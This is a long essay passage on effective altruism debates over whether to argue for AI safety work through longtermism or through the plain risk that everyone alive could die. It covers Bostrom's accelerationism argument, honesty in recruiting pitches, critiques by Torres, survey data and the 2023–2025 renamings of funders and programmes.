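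A stronger objection is that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living much longer. If so, superintelligence would offer far less, and the young would have the most to lose from an early launch. Bostrom replies that extra years look unattractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

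People also care about others. Bostrom accepts that a grandmother may want to delay superintelligence for her grandchildren's sake, even if an early launch would be better for her. But the young also love their parents and grandparents, who may not survive a delay, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel out. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive. A couple who hope to have children in ten years may want the world to last for that reason, and a calculation based on the couple's own lifespans leaves out their concern for those future children.

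One reader of the forum version of Bostrom's paper objected more generally that people want things a count of healthy years does not capture, such as happy lives for their children, a world that does not end and a world they can understand. The reader also complained that the comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent. Bostrom answered that a patient who will make the final decision can still use an analysis of the trade-offs. He added that he would not endorse the stance as the whole of morality, but thought it might be part of a more plausible view.

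Another reader compared the stance to that of someone who doesn't mind killing others to avoid dying. The reader argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. A third reader thought the stance was closer to the views of most people, who care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. Surveys give some support to both readers, as many Americans say that we have a duty to protect future generations but rank extinction below health care.

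The problem of consent is more serious if AI kills only some people. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The break-even formula would then favour a launch certain to kill 89 per cent of people if the remaining 11 per cent lived for 400 years. Hardly anybody would accept this, because the people who die receive nothing in return. A gamble in which everyone faces the same risk seems fairer, but a handful of companies would still be taking it on behalf of eight billion people. Bostrom did not intend the simple formula as a policy, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

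Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of speed, and calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He writes that he is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's reasoning implies that people his age have more to gain from an early launch than the young do, but Häggström disagrees with him about how dangerous a launch would be, which doesn't depend on Häggström's age.

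### Pausing and safety research

The best-known case for stopping AI does not depend on future generations. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI because they think it would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right about the risk, the break-even formula favours a ban for now. According to Bostrom, they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. He also describes people who would ban AI indefinitely over a one in ten chance of extinction. If they believed in radical life extension, they could not justify such a ban by the interests of people now alive alone, and would need a further reason, such as fairness, consent or the value of future generations.

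Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail even if waiting is the right choice in principle. It could come too early, leading people to refuse a second pause when they need one. Governments could exempt military projects, and development could move to less careful countries. A temporary ban could also become permanent. A longtermist has to take these dangers as seriously as anyone else, because a pause that makes the eventual launch more dangerous is bad on every view.

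The accelerationist argument does not weaken the case for safety research that causes no delay. If a successful AI would give people 400 more years, each of them would lose 400 years to extinction instead of 40. Each percentage point by which researchers lower the risk would then save ten times as many expected years of life as in the usual comparison with bed nets. People who accept the reasoning MacAskill imagines could support safety research more strongly than before, while opposing almost any attempt to slow AI down.

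Safety research can still backfire if the people who decide on a launch care mostly about themselves. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity. Suppose a developer will launch only if the chance that launching kills everyone is below 90 per cent. If researchers lower that chance from 95 to 85 per cent, the developer launches instead of holding back, and the overall chance that AI kills everyone rises from zero to 85 per cent.

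## Whether it is honest and safe to win people over by a reason that is not your own

A recruiter may think that AI safety deserves priority mainly because of future generations, and still tell a student that AI could kill her. The warning may be true, but she may conclude from it that the danger to people alive today makes AI safety the best use of her career. If the recruiter doubts that, he has let her make a large decision for a reason he does not find sufficient.

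### Lifland's objection and Alexander's defence

In August 2022 Alexander commented that he had trouble working out what question Lifland's cost estimates answered. He wrote that a normal person choosing between preventing the deaths of everyone she loves and giving chickens bigger cages would not base her answer on a count of healthy years. The movement did not follow such counts either, since it spent more on global health than on animal welfare and AI risk combined, although Lifland's table put both ahead of global health. Alexander added that a perfect philosopher would have many awkward questions to settle before reaching longtermism.

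Lifland replied that he was asking how to talk to people whose work, donations or policies the movement wanted. Alexander had claimed in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* that the two outlooks usually agree. Lifland thought this very unclear, so leaving out future people felt to him "intellectually dishonest to some extent". He would have objected less if the post had included what Alexander said in the comment, that his own longtermism rested on a feeling that extinction is extra bad. Lifland also drew the opposite lesson from the awkward questions. He argued that if many of them could reverse a calculation about people now alive, a speaker has more reason to mention the far future, which might outweigh them all.

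Alexander's example, a choice between one's family and a chicken's cage, makes the decision look easier than it is for many recruits. A doctor who treats malaria would have to leave children she can probably save in order to slightly lower the chance that everyone dies, so the comparison of costs matters a great deal to her.

Lifland thought candour mattered most with people who would work directly on the risks, because he wanted them to have coherent reasons. He was less sure about donors and still less sure about policymakers. Although policymakers spend other people's money, candour may matter less with them if Shulman and Thornley are right that a government should spend only what its citizens would pay. Citizens would pay mostly for their own safety, so the danger to them would be the proper reason for an official to act, even if the person making the case had a different one. Candour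 matters more with a researcher, because she has to choose projects for decades, and whether she cares about future people will affect which ones she picks.

### Appeals to the listener's own life

Lifland also objected to telling people to work on AI safety to protect themselves or their families, which he found even more mistaken than appealing to the interests of everyone now alive. He thought someone who cared only about a few people would do better to enjoy life with them.

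A rough calculation supports him. In the simple model of careers described earlier, one more person in AI safety lowers the chance of doom by ten in a million. If she has 40 years left to live, her work lengthens her own life by about three and a half hours on average. If she also counts 20 friends and relatives with as long to live, the total is about three days. Fear for her own life is a good reason to want governments to act but a poor reason to spend a career on the problem, because the argument for the career depends on the benefit to the other eight billion people.

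Lifland conceded that fear for oneself could be a useful motive, but advised people to "tread very carefully with incoherent justifications". He also wondered why someone who gives no weight to future people should care as much about strangers on another continent as about neighbours. A defender of the present-lives view can answer that strangers exist and can suffer, but that reason is not part of the appeal to "you and everyone you know".

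### Speakers who mean it and speakers who simplify

The charge of dishonesty does not apply to Nanda, who works on AI safety for the reason he gives. He wrote that people very rarely accept the case for danger from AI, decide that they do not care about future people, and then rationally choose a more pressing problem. If someone really reasons that way, he said, "more power to them". His argument may be incomplete because he did not compare costs, but that does not make it dishonest.

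Muehlhauser's position was more awkward. He thought the risk from AI was hard to reduce, so the case for funding AI safety over bed nets might depend on valuing future people, though AI safety could pass a government's test without that premise. Yet he thought that in many contexts the best pitch skips philosophy and tells people that humans will stop being the dominant species on the planet this century. He believed this warning and found it frightening, but a listener who asks him whether to stop funding bed nets needs to hear the premise about future people that he left out.

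It can be hard to tell whether speakers chose a message because they believe it or because it wins people over, since people tend to find their own message persuasive. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes two camps of people worried about AI. The incrementalists think moderation keeps governments and companies listening, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, thinks the public is tired of cautious wording. Alexander writes that both camps honestly believe their position and also, "coincidentally", think it makes better public relations.

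Starting with longtermism can also make people insincere. One commenter on Alexander's post had talked to many students and organisers in university groups who had serious reservations about longtermist philosophy but none about the practical aim of surviving the next century. If an introductory course presents the philosophy as the reason for the work, such students may leave or keep quiet about their doubts. Nanda wanted people who reject longtermism to feel welcome in AI safety, and feared that talk of 10³⁰ future people would put off some who already accepted the danger.

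### Goals and means

MacAskill worried less about candour than about the later consequences. He wrote that he gets nervous about any plan that does not promote what its supporters fundamentally care about, or a weaker version of it that leads in the same direction. People who share the goal can change their methods when the world changes or new evidence arrives, while people who have learned only the method may carry on with it. His examples were the campaigns against eating meat and nuclear power described earlier.

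In the meat example, the person who switches from beef to chicken for her health is acting sensibly on the reason she heard. The campaigner's mistake was to give her a reason that supports something he opposes. Recruits to existential risk work could likewise act sensibly on the reason they heard and turn to work on ordinary pandemics or, as MacAskill feared, start wanting AI sooner.

The nuclear example supports him less well. The environmentalists' concern for the environment eventually gave them a reason to support nuclear power, but they kept opposing it. People can cling to a method even when they share the goal behind it, so teaching recruits longtermism would not ensure that they adapt.

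MacAskill also advised people to promote the ideas they are least likely to abandon in the next ten years, preferably ones that don't depend on a long chain of speculative premises. For him that meant the weaker form of longtermism, but he accepted that other people might be more confident that transformative AI is a huge and neglected issue. By MacAskill's rule, then, Nanda should promote concern about the danger from AI.

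Overall, he proposed promoting both ideas, seeing which caught on, and shaping the successful ones in ways their promoters endorse. He called the ideas "memes", which one reader found off-putting because it sounded as if the movement were trying to trick people into a belief, when it should be offering arguments to people who want to judge an idea on its merits.

### What recruits would do if the danger shrank

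MacAskill warned that recruits would drift away if AI progress slowed. This has not happened, because progress has been fast, but his scenario is still a useful test of how much each kind of recruit's support depends on the forecasts.

Lifland assumed that $3 billion would remove 1 per cent of the risk from AI. If that stays true as the risk falls, saving a life costs $375 when the risk is 10 per cent, $3,750 when it is 1 per cent and $37,500 when it is 0.1 per cent. A recruit who counts only people now alive should switch to bed nets once the risk falls below about 0.8 per cent. A recruit who also counts a thousand future people for each living one should stay with AI until the risk falls below about 1 in 120,000, if we ignore any effect of bed nets on later generations.

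So the longtermist has reason to stay through much larger changes in the forecasts. Once the reason the other recruit was given no longer holds, she is right, from her point of view, to move to malaria work, and only her recruiter loses anything.

But longtermists also depend on uncertain beliefs. Howie, who had doubted that he would work on existential risk if the world were going to end in a thousand years, later preferred to say that he would probably not do it if the future held only about ten times as many beings as are alive today. He also said that he found animal welfare and global poverty more intuitively motivating, so the case for existential risk had to be strong before he would change careers. A good argument that humanity is unlikely to last could lead someone like him to return to those causes, even if the danger from AI had not changed.

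A longtermist who thinks the danger has passed may leave AI safety too, for example to improve institutions or save money for later centuries. MacAskill would count that as a success because the longtermist would still be serving the same goal, but the AI laboratory would lose a safety researcher either way.

Morale may matter as much as argument. The psychology professor who commented on Alexander's post thought that people who already understand the danger risk burnout, fatalism and paralysis, and that hopeful pictures of the future help prevent this. If he is right, longtermism might keep people in the field even if the danger brought them there. Nanda, however, said that intellectual satisfaction and his colleagues kept him going, and neither depends on a view about future people. The participants had no figures on how long people recruited by either argument stay.

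### People who accept the danger but not the values

A commenter on Nanda's post worried that recruits who agree about the facts but not about morality might be more willing to accept extra existential risk in exchange for power. The commenter did not think this was wholly hypothetical, and found it fairly plausible that people who accepted some, but not all, of the arguments about AI risk had founded both DeepMind and OpenAI. The commenter knew of nothing similar in biology.

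Transformer's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares also describes warnings about AI's power as "not just alarming, but intoxicating", and then discusses the young Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Someone who hears that a technology could end the world also hears that it will be extraordinarily powerful. Altman, who runs OpenAI, favored the plain existential risk case in 2022, asking on Twitter whether the argument that badly designed AI "could kill all of us" wasn't powerful enough without adding longtermism. His company was already building advanced AI, so accepting the danger does not commit a person to holding back.

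Longtermist values do not reliably prevent reckless gambles either. Another commenter pointed out that a longtermist who simply adds up lives should prefer a 99 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of settling the galaxies to the certainty that humanity survives on Earth for five billion years. With ten billion people at a time living for 80 years each, the safe option gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ lives. Greaves and MacAskill have suggested that the Milky Way could hold some 10⁴⁵ digital people, and 1 per cent of that is vastly more. Most longtermists would refuse the gamble, but they would need another principle to justify doing so, such as a rule against risking everyone's life without their consent.

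Nanda saw another weakness in his own pitch. It might teach people to work on AI and pandemics without teaching them to compare causes, though the movement arrived at those problems by comparing causes. He imagined that an early movement with the message "let's fight global poverty" might never have taken up longtermism, and admitted that a movement built on his message might miss the next important cause.

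Nanda accepted the trade-off because he did not expect to find a cause much more important than AI, perhaps one two to five times as important. His own figures partly support this. If AI has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, no other threat to people now alive can be more than five to ten times as large, since nothing is worse for them than certain death. But at his minimum of 1 per cent, another threat could be a hundred times as large, and a smaller problem could still take far fewer resources to solve. He thought recruits with an ordinary respect for evidence would notice if their cause turned out to be much less important than they had believed.

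### The charge that the plain pitch hides a longtermist programme

Lifland worried that longtermists were leaving out their best argument, but some of the movement's critics suspect them of hiding an alarming one. Émile Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, pointed to a 2019 forum post in which MacAskill compared a weak and a strong definition of longtermism. MacAskill thought the strong one was probably right but favoured the weak one, because much of the public found it attractive and the movement would achieve most of what it wanted if people accepted the weak version. Torres said MacAskill made this choice essentially for marketing reasons.

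MacAskill did not have to say anything he didn't believe, because anyone who accepts the strong claim also accepts the weak one. He gave his reasons on a forum that anyone can read, and he and Greaves defended the strong claim in a paper. But an audience that hears only the weak claim may wrongly assume the speaker believes nothing stronger.

Torres also noticed that *What We Owe the Future* has almost nothing about enormous populations of digital people, although they greatly strengthen the case in MacAskill's academic work. MacAskill said he had wanted to discuss the subject but ran out of space. Torres guessed that he feared it would sound too strange, but offered no direct evidence.

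Another of Torres's accusations concerns Ord's estimates, which people making the plain pitch often borrow. Torres suggested that Ord chose a total risk of one in six because people remember the odds of Russian roulette, and because the figure is alarming without being hopeless. Torres contrasted it with an estimate by the futurist Bruce Tonn, who put the chance of human extinction at perhaps one in tens of millions or less. The gap between the two estimates is a good reason to distrust any single figure, but it is not evidence of Ord's motives, and other surveys have produced estimates within a few times of his.

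The year after, when the heads of AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement warning about extinction, Torres (2023) argued in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* that such people were not really concerned with the fate of actual humans. Freethought Blogs' *They might turn me into a luddite at this rate* (2023) gives a more detailed version of the argument, attributing the statement mainly to "TESCREAL", Torres's name for a group of ideologies that look forward to a posthuman future among the stars. On that outlook, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* would be acceptable if humanity left the right kind of successors. The post concedes that not everyone who signed thinks this way.

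Some people use "extinction" in a sense that allows for successors, as the organisers of the 2025 forum debate did. A speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying that everybody now alive would die. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres makes a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most readers will take the title literally, but Yudkowsky and Soares mean that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence in the near future.

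In a reply to Torres's earlier essays, Avital Balwit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, objected that they quoted philosophers without the necessary context. For example, Torres quoted Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" but omitted that he was describing what follows for standard utilitarians. Torres answered in *A harmful idea* that the target was the view Bostrom set out, whether or not he held it. That is a fair way to criticise a view, but a critic who accuses someone of hiding a view needs evidence that the person holds it.

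Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* suggests that Torres may really be objecting to analytic moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments. Torres had already argued that the study of existential risk differs from most philosophy because its practitioners want to change the world, and that some of their ideas have reached powerful people such as Elon Musk.

Torres's strongest example concerns the mild version of longtermism. Joey hides a bomb that will kill a million people in a thousand years. Suzy invents something that will prevent a million happy people from being born in a thousand years. On a simple count of well-being they do equal harm, but most people would condemn only Joey. Torres calls it "very misleading" to explain longtermism by saying that future people matter, because listeners will think of Joey's victims. MacAskill's hiker resembles Joey, but the future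 people lost through extinction are like the people Suzy prevents from being born. So a speaker who opens with future generations may also be leaving out a premise that the listener would dispute.

Whether an undisclosed motive harms the listener depends on what she is persuaded to do. If she supports safety tests for AI because she does not want to die, the tests protect her whatever the speaker thinks about the far future. If she donates for the same reason and the fund builds refuges, which would save almost nobody now alive, she has a legitimate complaint.

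### Which reason to give first

Several people on both sides proposed much the same order, with the risks first and the long-term future later. Lifland suggested introducing existential or catastrophic risks before using the word "longtermism", and making clear that many of them could happen fairly soon. He would then explain that they deserve such priority partly because of the long future humanity could have if it avoids them. He recommended comparisons with causes that people already support partly for the sake of later generations, such as climate change. Ben, who thought the case for top priority needed some concern for the future, would also open with the danger and mention future generations a few steps later, while promoting longtermism separately. Nanda and his critic had reached a similar compromise for introductory courses.

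One of Alexander's commenters wanted speakers to be open about both their moral and their factual views from the start. The commenter thought this was the most honest approach and a sensible hedge, since a listener who accepts even a moderate version of either view will take the risks more seriously.

How soon a speaker must give his own reason depends on what he is asking for. Someone deciding whether to sign a petition for safety tests can act on the danger alone. A doctor thinking of leaving malaria work should hear, before she resigns, whether the recruiter thinks the move is worthwhile for people alive now, and how much of his confidence depends on benefits to people not yet born.

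## How the choice of name changed the movement and its organisations

Most people meet a movement without anyone explaining its reasons to them, and they judge from its names whether they would belong and what they would have to believe. For example, someone who worked on pandemic preparedness commented on Lizka's EA Forum post *“Longtermist causes” is a tricky classification* that they had assumed biosecurity was a "longtermist" cause, and felt uncomfortable about having no settled view on longtermism. After reading the post, they thought it reasonable to share the goals of the work without sharing the philosophy.

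Names also give critics something to attack. Torres, writing in Salon (2022), warned readers that effective altruists put a huge emphasis on marketing and "brand-management". Nathan Young, a member of the movement who thinks the weaker form of longtermism is correct, complained that many people had learned the word, misunderstood it and connected it with effective altruism, just as many in the movement stopped giving it high priority. Few people outside the movement were affected. According to one forum member, a Rethink Priorities survey in May 2022 found that between 2.6 and 6.7 per cent of Americans had heard of effective altruism.

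### Whether to call oneself a longtermist

In *Against “longtermist” as an identity*, Lizka (2022) advised people who care about the long-term future not to call themselves longtermists. The name usually commits them to four beliefs: that future beings matter morally, that they don't matter much less for living later, that the future could be enormous, and that people today can do something significant to help. The first two are moral beliefs, while the other two depend on facts. Lizka thought that many people in the movement who disagree with longtermism mainly doubt the last one.

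People find it harder to give up a factual belief once it has become part of who they are. Lizka imagined an American in 2012 who concluded that her money would do the most good in poor countries. She would hardly have called herself a "poor-country-ist", so if somebody later found a better way to help inside America, she could switch to it without losing part of her identity. Lizka's post quotes the blogger Eric Neyman, who thought it safer to identify with a question, such as how to improve the world most, than with an answer to it.

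Lizka also worried that people who join a group pick up its opinions. Someone may believe that future people matter and that engineered pandemics are the greatest threat to them. If she thinks of herself as a longtermist, and most longtermists she knows worry about AI, she may drop her own view without testing it. Lizka suggested that people simply state what they believe, for example that existential risks are real and deserve most of our effort.

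Zach Stein-Perlman replied that he was sure enough of the four beliefs to stop re-examining them, and that the argument would rule out almost any identity that involves beliefs. Lizka accepted that it proved too much and liked his suggestion of treating the two arguments as things to be wary of. Oliver Habryka thought "effective altruist" carried even more assumptions than "longtermist". Another commenter agreed that EA had in practice become a fixed list of answers: tested anti-poverty programmes, animal welfare, extreme pandemics and AI. Someone who strongly rejected all four would probably not feel part of the movement, however open it officially was. Names also help people who share a goal to find one another and cooperate.

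People who identify with reducing existential risk do worse on Lizka's first test than longtermists. Their identity depends on a forecast that can change within a few years, whereas a longtermist's depends mainly on whether anyone can predictably help the distant future.

### Members whom neither name describes

Many effective altruists work on poverty or farm animals, and a pitch based on existential risk describes their work no better than one based on longtermism. A commenter on *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* found it odd that Nanda's version read as the new pitch for EA as a whole when it left so many members "out in the cold". Nanda called this a fair criticism, but answered that most of the people who wrote introductory pitches, designed courses and gave career advice were longtermists, and already shaped their pitches to recruit for their own priorities. His advice would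 open the field to people who reject longtermism, but would not help newcomers who care most about malaria.

The same tension produced posts such as *EA is more than longtermism*, which concludes that EA has not become just longtermism. In *Can we agree on a better name than 'near-termist'?*, David Reinstein (2022) objected to calling everybody else "neartermist", a word he found negative and inaccurate. He quoted Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, who had remarked that few people defend the philosophical position that helping people sooner is better than helping them later. People called neartermists usually have a different reason for their priorities. For example, they may hold a person-affecting view and calculate that bed nets do the most for people who are sure to exist.

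Some members wanted to keep the name longtermism because it is hopeful. One argued that people have learned to ignore doomsayers, and that longtermism inspires them, while existential risk motivates them through fear. This fits the psychology professor's view that hopeful pictures of the future protect people from fatalism. But a hopeful name can also raise expectations, and Zabel thought the name "effective altruism" had already disappointed people in that way.

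### Zabel's proposal for recruiting

Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that paid for longtermist recruitment when she wrote her memo in July 2022, so her opinion carried weight, although she said it was not an official position. She asked readers to imagine waking up with no memory of the movement and then hearing the arguments that a catastrophe might be near. She thought they would want more people to work on the problem, but doubted that they would invent effective altruism and longtermism as the best way to find those people, because both ask newcomers to accept demanding ideas that the work does not require.

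Zabel's alternative message was that you and the people you love might die, and everything you have worked for might be destroyed, because a small group of people is doing reckless things with technology. The message added that trying to stop them is noble. Unlike Alexander's version, in which the danger comes from AI with the wrong goals, hers blames people. She also noted that many of the most popular stories are about saving the world.

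She hoped to reach people who nod along to the movement's ideas and then go and do something more exciting. Some find the ideas too utilitarian, or just don't share the movement's tastes. She had several further reasons:

- Newcomers sometimes expect an accessible way to be a good person, then find a movement that can be elitist and has drifted from its roots.
- People who want to discuss insect sentience freely and people who need to look respectable in Washington get in each other's way when they share a name.
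- Some members who work on global health and animals felt that existential risk was damaging their reputations and taking over their conferences.
- Much of the good done in global health and farm animal welfare comes from people with no interest in EA, so the same might be true of existential risk.

Zabel also warned her readers that they were probably biased about what would convince a stranger, because they had entered through effective altruism, enjoyed the company of the people it attracted and had earned their status in it.

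She proposed only "a medium-sized reallocation" for a few years, away from EA recruiting and towards courses, books, events and organisations about existential risk or AI safety. She still wanted EA recruiting to stay strong. She was unsure about building a separate "Existential Risk Forum", because such a site works only if most people use the same one. She also accepted that recruits with no wider altruistic values would be less helpful if the welfare of digital minds turned out to matter more than preventing AI from escaping human control, and the two goals conflicted.

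The best evidence against her was her own observation that she knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or biosecurity who had been drawn in by existential risk alone, though she thought this was less true by 2023. It is also weak evidence, because recruiters had spent a decade using EA ideas and most of the people she could count had come in that way.

### Objections to the proposal

Ollie Base broadly agreed with Zabel but pointed out that people have a reason not to disagree publicly with a funder, so the friendly reception of her post is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. He also worried that a movement that settles on one pitch early may miss the next important cause, a risk Nanda had acknowledged.

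Jelle Donders thought that a group built around existential risk could also become dogmatic, because its members would seldom compare their cause with others. Nick Laing doubted that fear would keep people committed. He argued that lasting movements, such as religions and the civil rights movement, were built on a developed philosophy, and he expected many people to agree that extinction is bad but few to devote their lives to preventing it. He still thought somebody should test the idea, and said he would love to be proved wrong.

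Vanessa, a researcher whose life's mission is to prevent AI catastrophe, was already an example of what Zabel hoped for. She is not a longtermist and is not sure she is an effective altruist. She cares far more about herself and the people around her than about strangers, and she would happily hire people who work on AI safety because they find the mathematics interesting. Unlike a longtermist, she would consider a disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of people about as bad as extinction.

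A commenter called Arepo accused Zabel, Nanda and Alexander of blurring existential risk and global catastrophic risk. Arepo objected that a recruiter tells people he wants to stop them and everyone they love from dying, and they later learn that he has little interest in nuclear war or in a pandemic that would kill "only" 90 per cent of people. Arepo thought the movement should either work more on such disasters or say plainly which causes it meant. David Nash observed that more people, particularly senior professionals, take an interest in AI safety or biosecurity than in existential risk as a category. Zabel agreed that some recruiting should be for specific causes, but thought newcomers still needed a broader term for ideas such as the difference between extinction and lesser catastrophes.

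### The new names

Organisations were changing their names during this discussion. Open Philanthropy still had a "Longtermism portfolio" when Berger (2023) published *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* on 10 May 2023. By 26 September, its *Blog Posts* page listed new jobs on the "Global Catastrophic Risks Team". Zabel published her memo between those dates. The table shows the main changes.

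| Old name | New name | In use by |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's Longtermism portfolio | Global Catastrophic Risks | September 2023 |
| Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism), Zabel's team | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | November 2023 |
| Giving What We Can's cause area "creating a better future" | "Reducing global catastrophic risks" | November 2023 |
| Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund | November 2023 |
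| Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Navigating Transformative AI | November 2025 |
| Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | November 2025 |

Barnes (2023) collected most of the 2023 changes in a forum post, *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, and guessed that worries about public relations explained them almost entirely. He expected the new names to bring in more people and money, which a longtermist should welcome, but they no longer covered projects such as reforming institutions or saving money for later generations. He was also disoriented by how fast the movement had gone from celebrating MacAskill's book to nearly disowning the word "longtermism", with hardly anyone admitting it.

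Two people involved in the changes disagreed with him about the motive. Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, said its decision "really was not based on PR". The organisation wanted a name that would suit both donors who give for the sake of future generations and donors who think catastrophe is likely enough to threaten people alive now. It would still recommend projects that make sense only to a longtermist. Zabel said she had drafted her argument in the summer of 2022 because people doing outreach were actually concerned about AI or other catastrophes but used words that described this concern badly. Vanessa added that the phrase "public relations" fits only if everyone doing the work is a longtermist, and she was not.

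The new name also covers a different set of disasters. A commenter, titotal, argued that catastrophes could be many orders of magnitude more likely than extinction, because a virus deadly enough to kill everyone would probably die out before it did. Another, Pablo, replied that the comparison should be with existential catastrophe, not extinction, since a few thousand survivors would remain vulnerable for a long time and might never rebuild. If titotal is right, a funder that takes its new name literally should spend much more on disasters that humanity would survive. Stephen Clare suggested the alternative "caring for future generations", which has warmer associations and would keep the distinction between disasters that humanity survives and those it does not.

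Open Philanthropy kept its interest in the future after dropping the old name. On its *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* page, it defines global catastrophic risks as those that could endanger billions of people, but also says it hopes to build a community devoted to "protecting the future of human civilization". By then the team had made more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million.

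The next names also moved away from risk. *Updating the name of Open Philanthropy's AI program* explains that "Navigating Transformative AI" better represents the work the funder intends to support. A lesser reason it gives is that it is better to describe what one is for than what one is against. The work could be framed as reducing the risk of missing the best outcomes, but the announcement prefers a clearer name. This interest in the best outcomes is close to MacAskill's concern with how good the future is if humanity survives, although the new name does not mention the future.

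Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives quite different reasons for the last change in the table. For most of its history the organisation had worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, but it now advised many donors. Outsiders confused it with better-known bodies, and it had largely stopped publishing notes on nearly every conversation, the early habit that "Open" referred to. The reasons do not include longtermism or effective altruism. At the same time, Zabel's old programme stopped being a separate unit, and the same people continued its work in two funds, one for AI and one for other catastrophic risks.

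### 80,000 Hours and a separate AI safety movement

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours went further than changing a label and announced that it would put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, because it thought AGI might come by 2030. It kept its older advice on other causes available. The people consulted for *Update on cause area focus working group* had already disagreed about whether 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on longtermism and existential risk. Three of the eight people who answered also wanted to remove "EA" from the EA Forum's name, and five did not.

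By then, people could enter AI safety without passing through effective altruism (EA). Some had always come through the rationality community, an online network devoted to clearer thinking, and newer campaign groups such as PauseAI, founded in 2023, require only agreement that companies should stop building ever more powerful AI. In 2025 some EA members thought the movement would fade as AI safety grew, while others wanted it to return to global health and animals. Others proposed that it take up the parts of the transition to AGI that AI safety groups neglect, such as the welfare of AI systems, the concentration of power and the governance of space. The value of working on several of these problems depends on future generations, so if the proposal succeeded, longtermism would remain useful inside EA even as AI safety recruiters stopped mentioning it.

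People still disagree about how useful longtermist philosophy is. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* argues that people don't need it to justify most high-priority work, and that for the rest, they learn more by discussing facts about the world. A participant in *Should we spend a lot of time talking about longtermist philosophy?* accepted that nobody needs longtermism to support work on catastrophic risks, but noted that it clearly affects how a funder such as Open Philanthropy ranks that work against other causes.

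### What members support

In the 2020 EA Survey, Rethink Priorities' regular questionnaire for people in the movement, respondents overall gave global poverty slightly higher priority than AI risk, and animal welfare much lower priority than either. But AI risk and biosecurity had the most support among the movement's most active members, the more than 500 respondents who worked for EA organisations and the 800 who did direct work on a cause. In 2022, highly engaged members again gave AI and biosecurity more support than others did, and poverty less. They also gave animal welfare more support than others did, though less than they gave AI or biosecurity.

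The survey also asked whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, a view that is strong longtermism or close to it. More people agreed than disagreed, but the answers fell into two groups, one mostly in favour and one mostly against.

A separate survey in 2024 asked about 250 people who worked on the movement's causes what they thought of its shift towards longtermist ones. About 30 per cent considered the shift positive and 35 per cent did not. About 25 per cent thought longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and 45 per cent disagreed. Participants also predicted one another's answers, and they expected much more enthusiasm for longtermism than the survey found.

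The two surveys are hard to reconcile. Rethink Priorities asked how much priority causes should have, while respondents to the other survey rated how promising causes were, which allowed them to rate every cause highly. They ranked global health and animal welfare above AI, whereas Rethink Priorities respondents who worked for EA organisations ranked AI above both. A member can also approve of work on AI and still resent the movement's shift. In other Rethink Priorities data, 16 per cent of people who were dissatisfied with the movement mentioned too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism.

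Rethink Priorities warned that it uses "longtermist" as shorthand for a group of causes, and that the division may have little to do with the value of future people. Members may instead disagree about how much to trust evidence that nobody can check. If so, changing the movement's name would not settle it.

### The public case without the far future

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 does not depend on concern for future generations. It calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" and avoids the word "existential", which also refers to humanity's potential. It gives no probability, no date and no reason why extinction would be bad. It places extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as anyone who counts only the living might, whereas a longtermist who agrees with Parfit thinks extinction far worse than a disaster that leaves survivors. Open Philanthropy,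 which funded the Center, had used the word "longtermism" for its own portfolio only weeks before the statement was published.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is plainer still, and its American subtitle says that superhuman AI "would kill us all". Readers can understand both without a view on the year 30,000. The main dispute left is whether the claim is true, a point Yglesias had already made about AI in general.

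The large funders now write in a similar way. When Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name, it justified spending on AI safety as a correction of market failure. It argued that companies that advance AI collect the rewards at once, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people, so competition leaves too little money for safety. This argument does not depend on longtermism. The announcement describes a "narrow window" for safeguards and does not mention future generations.

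These documents are evidence that the plain existential risk case had become normal in public, but not that Alexander or Nanda caused the change. Shulman had made a similar argument in 2021, and authors who want signatures or sales have their own reasons to leave out population ethics.

### What the debate caused, and what FTX and AI progress caused

Zabel wrote her memo in July 2022, before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and ChatGPT appeared that November. Neither event can have given her the idea, though both could have affected whether others accepted it. When she published the memo in June 2023, she added that the progress of AI now seemed a stronger reason than all the others she had listed. She later said that expecting powerful AI sooner had substantially increased her preference for "global catastrophic risk" over "longtermism".

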